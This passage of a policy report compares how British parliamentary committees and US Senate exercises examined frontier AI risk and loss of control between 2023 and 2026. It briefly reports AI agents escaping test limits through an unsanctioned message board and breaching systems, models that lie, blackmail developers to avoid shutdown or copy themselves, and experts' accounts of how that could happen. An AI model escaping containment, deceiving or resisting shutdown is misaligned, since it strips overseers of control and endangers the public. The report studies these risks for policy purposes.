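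Wendy Hall introduced the subject of safety. In 2023 she had complained to the Lords that the government was focused too narrowly on safety and security risks. Now she wanted Britain to lead in AI assurance, which means testing AI products and vouching for them before release. She said that companies could release anything they liked, and that "it is like we are running an experiment that we cannot undo". When Madders asked about the risks, she said that products could endanger personal, company or national safety. Alison Griffiths, a Conservative, asked how anyone should decide which systems to allow into the world. Hall replied that nobody knew yet, but that there was time to work it out. She also said that AI companies "cry wolf all the time", citing Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release.

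Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat, ended the session by saying that the risks were big and that he doubted the government was taking them seriously enough. In reply, Hall talked about the United Nations and the right to know whether a video is real. Frontier risk counts as mentioned in this session because members asked about testing but hardly discussed what the tests should look for.

In June the Business and Trade Committee's panel on small firms discussed productivity, skills and tax credits. Maynard, who said he would be "a bit contrary", asked whether AI might put large numbers of people out of work very quickly. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition told the committee that recent events had shown the danger of relying on one supplier of AI models. She said firms in sensitive fields might want a model they could run offline so that "it cannot be switched off". By November the committee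 was worried that the government had no power to stop a model's deployment.

On 8 July Byrne told the Business and Trade Committee's witnesses that it was finishing its inquiry. The first panel that day discussed taxi drivers, call centres, management training and the use of algorithms to set pay. Then, in the inquiry's last session, Maynard asked the ministers six questions in a row about frontier risk, out of 43 that the committee put to them.

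He first raised the AI Security Institute's lack of legal power to demand models from companies before release. Narayan replied that the voluntary system was working. No country outside the United States had obtained early access by law, as far as he knew, and Britain was the only other country whose institute could test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. Narayan said that anyone who wanted to change the system had to show that a law would work better.

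The argument is reasonable, but the access it defends depends on the companies' continued goodwill. Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify that the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, and had only interim results for two Anthropic models because testing time was so short. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee more detail.

Maynard then quoted a government paper on AI in 2030, which warned of "potentially even existential harms" without government intervention. Narayan considered that scenario improbable but serious. He said the institute was studying loss of control, cyber and weapons risks, and called these "the single most important set of risks for our country". He did not think stopping dangerous models was practical, because capable Chinese models were spreading openly and Britain had no authority over them. The country would have to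 become more resilient.

The adoption mandate did not keep safety out of the hearings. Frontier risk counts as examined in July, but loss of control counts only as mentioned, because Narayan raised it himself and nobody asked him how it might happen. The examination of frontier risk depended almost entirely on Maynard. Madders returned to the government's scenarios only to ask whether each would need a different regulatory approach. When Byrne finally asked the three ministers what they would advise the next prime minister, they talked about adoption, workers' involvement, and making chips in Britain. Narayan mentioned the AI Security Institute in a list of public bodies that had done well.

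### From July to the October hearing

OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face that same month. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, wrote to Narayan about the breach on 4 September (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She said that the agents had escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. Byrne sent his own letter about AI regulation on 16 September. Narayan (2026) replied a week later, welcoming Byrne's plan for a hearing on "trust and AI security".

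By then the business committee had invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence on 13 October. *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) described the hearing as urgent. The committee's announcement of 22 September, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), placed the hearing within existing work on "the UK's economic strategy for AI".

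The suggested questions included whether the law should require safety testing before release, what would prevent a race to the bottom, and whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour, unauthorised replication and "evidence that human control may be failing". These had little to do with economic strategy in the usual sense. The last is plainly about loss of control, and the committee published it three weeks before announcing a safety inquiry. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal can't have prompted it, because that became public about two days later.

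### The hearing and the second mandate

The hearing had three panels of about an hour each, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists with their posts:

- Four safety researchers came first: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards and Geoffrey Irving of Resolution.
- Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each sent one representative to the second panel.
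- The officials were Henry de Zoete, director of the AI Security Institute, and two senior civil servants, from the Cabinet Office and the new department.

The first panel included former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. In *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, Koopman (2026) reports that one former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that AI companies were taking "catastrophically high" risks, and that an Anthropic employee had put the chance of AI plotting against humanity at five per cent. This figure is a second-hand account of one employee's guess, not a company estimate. An AI system that plots against people is a clear case of active loss of control, and no one had described anything like it to the academics at the committee's April session or the ministers at its July session.

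The panels were well ordered, because the committee could put the researchers' evidence to the companies and then ask officials what the government would do about it. But at least three of the four companies sent policy staff, who were better placed to explain their employers' positions than to explain how a model had got out of a test.

On 14 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced the new inquiry, which it said had begun with the previous day's hearing. Its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) cites as reasons a week of public friction over AI safety, new whistleblower testimony, resignations by safety experts and warnings from senior security figures. Byrne said the companies were in disarray over what rules they needed, and officials had admitted that the government still hadn't decided how or when to act.

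The new title, "AI adoption, safety and governance", puts adoption first, but Byrne said the inquiry's purpose was to "map the new risks" and propose rules to keep AI safe. The mandate therefore fits a safety framing best, though not a pure one. It also differed in form from the workforce mandate. The inquiry has no planned end, and the committee intends to return to unanswered questions and check what the government and companies have done about its recommendations. The committee planned separate calls for written evidence on particular parts of the work, each with its own questions, rather than starting with a general call.

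Targeted calls suit a subject that changes every few weeks, because their questions don't have to stay relevant for a year. But they make it less likely that someone will point out a problem the members haven't thought of.

### The ten gaps

The committee agreed its report on 10 November and published it on 18 November. Six of the ten gaps the committee identified had already come up, at least in part, with the academics in April or the ministers in July.

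| What the UK lacks | Earlier discussion with the April academics or July ministers |
|---|---|
| Definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Griffiths asked how to decide what to release |
| Legal powers of access to models | Maynard asked about the AI Security Institute's lack of them |
| Independent verification of safety claims | Hall argued for an assurance industry |
| Controls on internal deployment, training and containment | None |
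| Safety evidence before release | Hall said companies could release products without testing |
| Mandatory incident reporting | None |
| Powers to restrict or halt deployment | Maynard pointed out that the government could not stop a release |
| Safeguards for irreversible release | Narayan discussed the spread of open Chinese models |
| Liability and redress | None |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None |

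An irreversible release is one a developer can't take back. It happens when a company publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. A power to halt deployment would do little about a model that thousands of people have already copied.

The gap in controls on training and internal deployment matters most for loss-of-control risks. An inquiry into costs for businesses and the workforce would not obviously cover dangers that arise before any business adopts a system. The gap is also one of the hardest for Britain to close. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that most of the firms developing the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. Narayan had said in July that none of the companies whose models the institute tests was incorporated in Britain or trained its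 models there. A British rule on containment would therefore probably have to work through the companies' sales in Britain.

The opening chapter lists "loss of control" between misuse and cyberattacks. The committee warned that such risks may outpace Britain's ability to understand, monitor and mitigate them, but the warning comes in a paragraph mostly about open-weight models, which it called "difficult to control once released". That differs from the usual meaning of loss of control, because a government can lose control over who uses a model while the model still does exactly what its users tell it. The committee came closer to the usual meaning in its summary, where it wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments and bypassed safeguards. The section on containment is enough for both loss of control and frontier risk more generally to count as examined in the report. Both also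 count as examined in the recommendations, because the committee made recommendations on every gap.

### The five approaches

The committee thought that no single kind of law would be enough, and that Britain may need five together:

- targeted legislation and regulation for known risks
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies
- criminal penalties for misusing models to cause harm
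- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Criminal penalties for misuse deter people, so they would do nothing about loss of control, where a model causes harm against everyone's wishes. Digital rights mostly help people after an AI system has treated them badly. A duty to prevent harm is more promising because it would apply to the developer whether or not anyone intended the harm, and it could cover dangers that nobody had thought to list. But someone must decide how much prevention is enough, as with Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence, so the duty depends on Britain agreeing risk thresholds, the first of the committee's ten gaps.

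### Safety as a condition of adoption

The committee presented all this as a way to get more out of AI. It cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, and calculated that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. The committee argued that these gains required businesses and public services across the country to use AI, which they would not do if they did not trust it. It said recent incidents had damaged that trust, so managing the risks was necessary for growth.

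The evidence from the workforce inquiry only weakly supports this argument, though it is convenient for a committee that shadows a business department and may appeal to ministers who care more about growth than about AI safety. Paul Wilson of the Federation of Small Businesses said that up to 55 per cent of small firms were using AI. Many people believed that the models gave inaccurate answers, and the belief was stronger among firms that used AI than among those that didn't. Baroness Lane-Fox, who chairs the London taskforce on AI and jobs, described people who were angry with OpenAI in the abstract but couldn't live without ChatGPT.

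Distrust seemed to affect how far businesses went in adopting AI. Wilson said that concerns about using AI securely, ethically and responsibly held back 27 per cent of small firms. His example was a fashion business that gave up on AI-assisted T-shirt designs because it could not tell who would own them, a problem that a law on containing frontier models would not have solved.

The argument also has a drawback for safety. If the reason to manage a risk is that it damages trust, there is little reason to manage a risk the public can't see. A model that deceives its testers in a laboratory doesn't damage anyone's trust until someone finds out. The committee still included internal deployment in its list of gaps, so the list is better than the committee's main argument for closing those gaps.

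### Did the new mandate cause the change?

The dates are evidence against the idea that the mandate's wording produced the committee's interest in safety. The committee had written its questions about failing human control by 22 September, took evidence on 13 October, and announced the mandate the next day. It may have privately decided on a safety inquiry earlier and not mentioned it in September, but even then its interest in safety would have led to the wording.

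Changes in membership can't explain much either, since nearly all the members were the same. Maynard had raised risks at each of the three earlier hearings without turning the inquiry towards them. His colleagues changed their minds between July and September, most likely because of incidents. Onwurah's letter about Hugging Face supports this, because she leads a committee with a different remit and was asking similar questions within weeks. The new department and prime minister may have helped by giving Byrne's committee a better claim to the subject while policy was unsettled.

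In its opening paragraphs, the report cites evidence from the workforce inquiry to support the case for growth, not the account of the dangers. The committee used Hall's April evidence to support the point that Britain could export AI assurance. Another footnote, on AI's benefits, appears to refer to Narayan's July answers about economic growth. The table of gaps is better evidence than these footnotes that the committee's thinking on safety began under the workforce mandate.

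The new mandate probably affected the report more than the hearing. Under the old one, the committee would have had to cover whistleblowers and containment in a report on small firms, skills and management. Australia's joint committee did something similar in the same month, putting its safety proposals in a much broader report. A separate inquiry let Byrne's committee write a whole report on safety and gave it a reason to check later whether the government had acted.

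### What the speed cost

The committee agreed on the report four weeks after the first hearing. The workforce inquiry had allowed more than three weeks for written evidence alone, so a general call for evidence in October would have taken up nearly all of those four weeks.

The witnesses on 13 October knew a lot about AI models, AI companies and government. None represented an insurer, a consumer group or a law firm, although the committee later made recommendations on liability and redress and wrote a chapter on digital rights. No business that merely uses AI appeared that day either. Such a business could have said whether stronger safety laws would lead it to use more AI, the claim on which the committee based its case.

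The committee had good reasons to hurry. Officials had just told it that the government was undecided, and a report in November could influence that decision, while a more thorough one the following summer might not. The committee also called this the first report in a series, dealing mainly with short- and medium-term measures within Britain, so it can return to liability or businesses' trust later. Alongside the report, it published a call for evidence on a different subject, Britain's role in securing a global convention on AI safety and security during its G20 presidency in 2027.

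## The British human rights committee's inquiry into AI regulation, 2025–2026

In July 2025 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of the British Parliament, opened an inquiry into how the law should protect human rights from AI. It reported on 14 September 2026, two months before the business committee published its report on AI safety. The human rights committee questioned two professors about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and one member connected it to the right to life. But the summary of the committee's report is about discrimination, privacy and remedies, and does not mention the danger from superintelligence. The mandate allowed the committee to report on loss of control but gave it no particular reason to.

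### A remit limited to human rights

The Joint Committee on Human Rights has a standing remit to consider "matters relating to human rights in the United Kingdom", excluding individual cases, according to the front pages of its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It can therefore examine any technology that it can connect to a right. The committee could examine a threat AI poses to people's lives, but not AI safety in general.

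The inquiry aimed to explore what regulation might safeguard human rights when AI technologies are "being developed and used", according to UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Whittaker writes in *Parliamentary Inquiry Launched on Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence* that the terms of reference covered three areas, the first being AI's effects on rights such as privacy. He says the concerns behind the inquiry were privacy, bias and discrimination, and opaque systems that make it harder to get justice.

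The mandate was framed as a list of harms and apparently mentioned neither frontier risk nor loss of control. But the word "developed" made it broader than the Australian Senate's 2024 terms of reference, which covered only the uptake of AI. A model that escaped during training could fall within the British mandate if it endangered someone's rights.

### Submissions and witnesses

The committee accepted written evidence until 5 September 2025, six weeks after the launch, and received more than 70 pieces. Some focused on the listed rights. *Written evidence (RAI0087) submitted to the Joint Committee on Human Rights* called for bias assessments of high-risk systems and a reversed burden of proof to help victims of algorithmic discrimination. A University of Southampton submission, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence*, called for clear liability where several organisations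 are involved in one system. These examples don't show whether other submissions discussed loss of control.

The main hearings ran from October to February.

| Date | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Two researchers and a broadcaster; campaigners, including Big Brother Watch and Privacy International |
| 17 December 2025 | Three lawyers; two American professors |
| 14 January 2026 | Locai Labs, Good Tech Advisory and LawZero |
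| 21 January 2026 | Google |
| 4 February 2026 | The regulators for online safety, data protection and equality |
| 25 February 2026 | Meta and Microsoft; the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan |

The company witnesses reflected the mandate. Google sent its global head of human rights, Meta a deputy chief privacy officer, and Microsoft the manager of a team called Tech for Society. They were well placed to discuss privacy or discrimination, but probably less able to explain how their companies test models for dangerous abilities. Members raised the subject anyway, and Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* includes existential risk among the topics they put to Meta, Microsoft and Narayan.

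### Superintelligence and the right to life

The chair, Lord Alton, wrote in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025) that he had begun by quoting Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton on AI's existential threats, to put the inquiry in context. His witnesses that day were less interested in those threats. Kevin Fong, a doctor and broadcaster, called the "spectre" of artificial general intelligence a distraction (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2025). He worried more about AI's ability to pass as a person, as when people turn to chatbots for therapy.

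Alton returned to the subject on 17 December. According to the *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), the witnesses were Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville, and Ethan Mollick, who studies AI in work and education at the University of Pennsylvania. Baroness Lawrence asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves, and both men said no. Yampolskiy argued that the companies' intentions hardly mattered, because none had explained how it would control a superintelligent system. He said that models in tests had already lied, tried to escape and resorted to blackmail.

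Lord Murray asked how anyone could stop the development of superintelligence. Yampolskiy suggested that governments ban it where they have control, while allowing narrow systems built for one problem. The training data would help distinguish the two, since a biology system might need only DNA data, whereas a general system needs almost all available data. He admitted that this would at best delay the problem.

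Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, then connected superintelligence to human rights. Citing "the most fundamental human right, which is the right to life", he asked the witnesses how worried they were about superintelligence on a scale of one to ten. He had read the introduction to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book someone had sent him that argues against building superintelligence. Yampolskiy said eleven. Mollick, who was more sceptical, said five, but told members not to let that discourage them from "listening to the 11s".

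When asked for two recommendations, Yampolskiy said Britain should declare uncontrolled superintelligence a national security threat and ban its development. Mollick wanted a fast-moving public body that followed the latest models closely and public investment in a few useful applications. Alton said he was struck by Yampolskiy's comparison with treaties on weapons of mass destruction.

In January the committee heard from Iulian Serban of LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI with no goals of its own. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he described power-seeking and deception in current models and warned of "catastrophic consequences, including the loss of human life". Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, then asked about guardrails for frontier systems. Serban compared the companies' current approach to taping over holes in an infinite roof. If a model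 explains how to build a bomb, its developer teaches it to refuse that question, and then someone asks for the same instructions as part of a film script. He wanted independent auditors to see the training data and the developers' internal processes as well as the finished model. The rest of the session was mostly about bias, privacy, transparency and liability.

On 25 February Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which regulators could block an AI system before release. According to the *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), he gave restrictions on automated decisions as the obvious example and said most other rules applied after release. He also welcomed a change he had noticed at a recent summit in India, where governments had talked less about "abstract, very long-term questions" and more about people's daily experience. Five months later he told the business committee that loss of control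 was among the most important risks facing the country.

We count loss of control as examined in the hearings because of the December session, and frontier risk because Sobel and Serban discussed safeguards for frontier models at some length.

### Three rights in the report

In its summary, the committee focused on equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, and the right to an effective remedy. Its examples were fake sexual images of women and girls, profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline without good reason, and facial recognition in public places.

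The committee's main finding about responsibility was that large developers have "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, had explained in October that a discriminatory tendency in a large language model spreads to every product other firms build on it. An employer using one of those products to sort job applications can't audit the underlying model and may lack the expertise to try. Yet the government's written evidence, as Chakrabarti quoted it, held deployers accountable for discriminatory results. The committee wanted responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

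The committee called for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations, including due diligence duties for developers and a ban on systems that infer people's emotions. The final chapter of the committee's report has a section on prior approval for high-risk activities, the kind of power Chakrabarti had asked about.

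Several terms used to discuss frontier risk came up at the hearings.

| Term | Use at the hearings |
|---|---|
| "Loss of control" | Yampolskiy's nearest phrase was "uncontrolled general superintelligence" |
| "Existential" | Alton, Yampolskiy and Mollick, about AI's threat to humanity |
| "Catastrophic" | Serban, about current AI systems |
| "Frontier" | Sobel and Serban, about the most advanced models |
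| "Right to life" | Swayne, about superintelligence |

None of these terms appears in the report's summary, introduction or chapter headings. The closest remark in the summary is that the government had taken important steps to reduce some risks, "especially around national security". A discussion of threats to life would most naturally appear in the report's four or so pages on "Other rights" or its two on the AI Security Institute, but the summary includes no such discussion.

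The new duties could still reduce frontier risk. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel, by then the chair, called for protections covering the whole supply chain and life cycle of AI. Such a law could apply to a frontier model before release. But the summary proposes banning the most dangerous "uses" of AI, and a model may break out of its developer's test environment before it has any users. The due diligence duty would help only if it covered a developer's internal work as well as the effects on customers and the public.

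Timing explains some of the report's emphasis. The oral evidence ended in February, before OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare portal and Hugging Face. The Joint Committee on Human Rights acknowledged many high-profile developments since it finished taking evidence, and said it might return to the subject. However, Yampolskiy and Serban had already given it ample material. A change in membership may also have mattered. Sobel did not attend the December session on superintelligence, and of the six members who did, only Alton, Murray and Swayne were still on the committee when it reported.

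### Could the duty to protect life cover loss of control?

Human rights law gave the committee a way to pursue Swayne's question. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has long held that states must take steps to protect people as well as refrain from killing them. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the court said that authorities must take reasonable measures against a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life if they know or ought to know about it. This rule doesn't suit loss of control, because nobody can say who would die or when.

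The later case of *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004) fits better. It concerned a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the gas two years earlier. The court found a violation of Article 2 and held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing, operation and supervision. The duty did not depend on knowing in advance which residents would die.

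By this reasoning, the committee could have asked whether voluntary testing of frontier models was enough to meet Britain's duty to protect life. The government could hardly claim ignorance, since its own AI Security Institute was studying loss of control. The comparison is imperfect because engineers understood how methane explodes, whereas Mollick and Yampolskiy disagreed about whether superintelligence was likely. Courts also allow governments a good deal of choice in how to reduce a risk, and most frontier developers train their models outside Britain. A claimant would probably struggle to prove a violation before a disaster.

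But a parliamentary committee can examine any matter relating to human rights without proving a violation, and the possible death of large numbers of people is plainly such a matter. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made this connection a week before the committee reported. He told the Human Rights Council that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful", according to New Vision's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity', says UN rights chief* (2026).

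### The case for documented harms

The committee had good reasons to give most of its attention to existing harms. Birtwistle told members that the evidence on current risks was mature, with little reasonable doubt about their existence or causes, whereas extreme risks were less well understood. People affected by existing harms also need help now. Fong described a Norwegian man whom a language model had falsely accused of murdering two of his children. The company behind the model had offered him little when he protested, and he had since taken legal action.

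Privacy International's *PI response to inquiry of UK JCHR on human rights and AI* (2025) describes AI as a field full of "speculation, ambition, and science fiction". For that reason, the campaign group always examines a particular use, its purpose and the people it affects. This lets it identify which right is at stake and who should answer for the harm. An inquiry into AI's threat to humanity can't be nearly so specific, and a right to a remedy wouldn't help people who had died.

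These are reasons to give loss of control less space, but not to leave it out. Birtwistle himself thought it sensible to prepare for plausible extreme risks. Waiting for documentation is also dangerous when AI progresses faster than experts expect. Mollick recalled that in 2022 leading forecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it then did. The same laws can also sometimes address both existing harms and loss of control. On the day the committee published its report, Türk said in an open letter that voluntary self-regulation was "nowhere near sufficient" either to address existing harms or to stop advanced models from circumventing safeguards (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*, 2026).

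Ministers have so far not acted on the report, though its focus on documented harms might also have been expected to make that easier. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says that the deadline passed with no commitments.

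## United States: Senate forums and hearings, the House task force and the AI Action Plan, 2023–2025

Between 2023 and 2025, senators, members of the House of Representatives and the White House ran four large exercises on AI policy. None began with terms of reference like those of an Australian or British inquiry, so the nearest equivalent is the text that launched each one. Three of those texts put American innovation or dominance first. In one of the three, a speech, the Senate majority leader also promised a session on "doomsday scenarios". The session produced detailed evidence on loss of control, but the senators used little of it in their published plan.

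| Exercise | Founding text | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Insight Forums | Speech by Chuck Schumer, June 2023 | Nine closed forums with more than 150 experts | A 31-page roadmap, May 2024 |
| "Oversight of AI" hearings | The titles of the hearings, 2023–2024 | 21 witnesses at six public hearings | A short outline for a law, but no full report |
| House task force | Announcement by the two party leaders, February 2024 | More than 100 experts | A report, December 2024 |
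| AI Action Plan | Executive order, January 2025 | More than 10,000 public comments | A plan, July 2025 |

### The doomsday forum

Schumer announced the forums in a speech that the Senate Democrats published as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He called innovation "our north star" and argued that AI development would slow or stop if people thought it unsafe. But he named "the risk of being unable to manage this technology altogether" among AI's dangers, and "Guarding against doomsday scenarios" was one of his ten topics for the forums. The speech has an adoption framing because Schumer put innovation first. Unlike the Australian adoption mandates, it made extreme risks a separate topic, so frontier risk counts as examined in the mandate and loss of control counts as mentioned.

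Schumer thought ordinary hearings, where each senator gets five minutes for questions, were too slow for AI. He and three colleagues, the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich, instead moderated private roundtable discussions among experts. The public can read the participants' written statements but has to rely on their accounts of what people said in the room.

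The eighth forum, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", took place on 6 December 2023 with 17 participants. Alignment means making AI systems pursue what people intend. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and an hour for solutions, and said he wanted to discuss the risks "in concrete and sober terms". He then asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be disastrous for humanity. Each person had 30 seconds to answer and also had to give a "p(hope)", according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). One participant told Axios that the answers varied widely and that some people declined to give one (*What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*, 2023).

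Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who had given evidence to the House of Lords that September, objected to the question. He told Miller that the threat was "a decision problem" and that people were not "just trying to predict the weather". He also said that the participants who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. Nobody can check this claim without a transcript. Financial interest can't fully explain the participants' views, because Anthropic and OpenAI had the most obvious financial interest there and both submitted statements that took catastrophic risk seriously.

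### Evidence on loss of control

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a Turing Award winner, explained how people might lose control of AI. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, gave three ways an AI system could end up with a harmful goal. Someone might deliberately tell it to preserve itself above all else. Its developers might fail to give it the goals and safety limits they wanted, since nobody knows how to do this reliably. Or a system that learns from rewards might come to treat reward as its goal, and take control from its operators so that it could reward itself.

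A capable system with such a goal would have reasons to deceive people, gather resources and copy itself to other machines to avoid being shut down. Bengio also described passive loss of control, in which competition pushes organisations to hand over decisions to AI.

*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) compared badly specified goals to the wish of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. It added that the problem was worse with large language models, because they learn by imitating people and their developers don't know what objectives they pick up. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, was the most pessimistic. His *Written statement* (Bourgon, 2023) called human extinction the most likely outcome if developers built such AI before solving alignment.

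The companies were calmer but did not dismiss the danger. In *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, Kaplan (2023) said Anthropic saw no imminent concern in the models then available. He distinguished catastrophes caused by misuse from those caused by models acting on their own against their designers' intent. He also said Anthropic's policy could require it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry*, Mądry (2023) listed "model autonomy" among four catastrophic risks that OpenAI was studying, alongside persuasion, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

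Janet Haven, who runs Data & Society, a research institute that studies AI's effects on people, thought the forum had the wrong subject. In *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023), she argued that doomsday threats were "unprovable and unfalsifiable", while biased medical treatment and false arrests were already happening. She made a stronger case for her practical proposal, which was that Congress should require testing, reporting and the option of not using a system. She pointed out that these rules would also help to catch new dangers.

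Two investors objected for a different reason. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Martin Casado, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, listed "AI Doomerism" among the greatest technological risks. Casado (2023), in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, worried that large companies would use safety rules to shut out start-ups and open-source developers, and that the United States would fall behind China. The concern about large companies is reasonable, since a licence costs a small firm proportionately more than a big one. Casado also wrote that the industry had "now solved" the problem of explaining how models reach their conclusions, but Kaplan, whose company was working on it, told the same forum that it was "a very difficult problem".

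Frontier risk and loss of control both clearly count as examined in the written evidence and at the forum. But few senators heard the discussion. Miller lists only two besides the four hosts, compared with five at that afternoon's forum on national security.

### What reached the roadmap

At the end of the eighth forum, Schumer named four points he thought everyone could agree on. The last, in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* (2023), was that alignment research is "key to decreasing existential risk from AI systems" and that the federal government should help it happen quickly.

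In May 2024 the four hosts, as the Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The introduction lists "potential doomsday scenarios" among the concerns that had brought them together, but the list of forums gives the eighth a new title, "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". The policy pages do not contain the words "existential", "catastrophic" or "doomsday", and the phrase "loss of control" appears nowhere in the document. An appendix summarises the eighth forum in one paragraph.

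The table compares proposals from the eighth forum with the nearest passages in the roadmap.

| Proposal at the forum | Nearest passage in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Developers must show that a dangerous model is safe before full training (Bengio) or before release (Russell) | Committees should work out when to require evaluation before deployment |
| A regulator should be able to switch off unsafe systems (Bengio) | None |
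| Systems that copy themselves or break into other computers must come off the market (Russell) | None |
| Government should license frontier AI development (Bourgon) | None |
| Government should keep a registry of advanced AI chips (Bourgon) | Committees should look into security mechanisms built into chips |
| Government should support alignment research (Bengio, and Schumer's closing statement) | Committees should support research on risks from AI capabilities; alignment is not named |
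| Government should fund tests for dangerous capabilities (Bourgon) | Congress should fund federal AI testing and the US AI Safety Institute |

The roadmap's section on risk is about a page and a half long. The Senate AI Working Group encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and committees to consider rules based on what a system can do. This approach was a better starting point for frontier risk than the blanket "high-risk" label that Australia's Senate committee proposed that year. The working group also addressed AI-assisted bioweapons and asked when an AI system might be so powerful that the government should classify it like nuclear secrets. Frontier risk therefore counts as examined in the roadmap and its recommendations.

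Loss of control is harder to find and counts as mentioned at best. The closest passage is a recommendation on AGI in the section on national security. The group noted that people disagreed about what AGI means, and asked committees to define it, estimate how likely it was and how great the risks would be, and then develop a policy. Bengio and others had already described the risks of AGI in December, but the group left the question for committees to take up again.

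Disagreement among the experts explains some of this. The roadmap was meant to identify areas of consensus, and the group recorded that participants "varied substantially" in how worried they were. Schumer probably overstated the consensus when he claimed that everyone agreed on alignment research, since Casado is unlikely to have agreed that existential risk needed reducing. But the group also recorded agreement that more research was needed, and the roadmap could easily have named alignment research, given that it recommended at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation.

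The national security forum, held on the same day, had much more influence on the roadmap. *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer, 2023) lists "robust investments to grow the defense AI industry" among the forum's points of agreement, and the roadmap has three pages on national security and a separate list of defence projects to fund. These proposals suited a plan about innovation and clearly fell within the remit of existing committees and agencies. No Senate committee was responsible for AGI, and most members of the committees that would have to take it up had not attended the eighth forum. Giving a subject its own session guaranteed that experts would testify about it, but did not make anyone responsible for turning the testimony into recommendations.

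Critics said the senators had committed to little. IAPP's *U.S. Senate AI working group releases roadmap* described "minimal calls for explicit guardrails". The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for laws against catastrophic AI risk, complained in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) that "the roadmap has no destination".

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal held six public hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. The hearings shared the title "Oversight of AI", and each had its own subject, such as principles for regulation, journalism or election deepfakes. The shared title is neutral and only two of the six subjects are specific harms, so the series fits none of the four framings well. No title mentioned frontier risk or loss of control.

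The subcommittee heard about both anyway at its second hearing, in July 2023, which had the general subject "Principles for Regulation". The witnesses were Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to the *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*, Amodei saw "a substantial risk" that AI systems would, within two to three years, enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He thought the longer-term risks were at least potentially real, but that it might be best to approach them indirectly by dealing with nearer ones. Russell drew on his testimony from this hearing in his statement for the doomsday forum four months later. The choice of witnesses had brought loss of control to the Senate's attention well before the Senate held a session on it.

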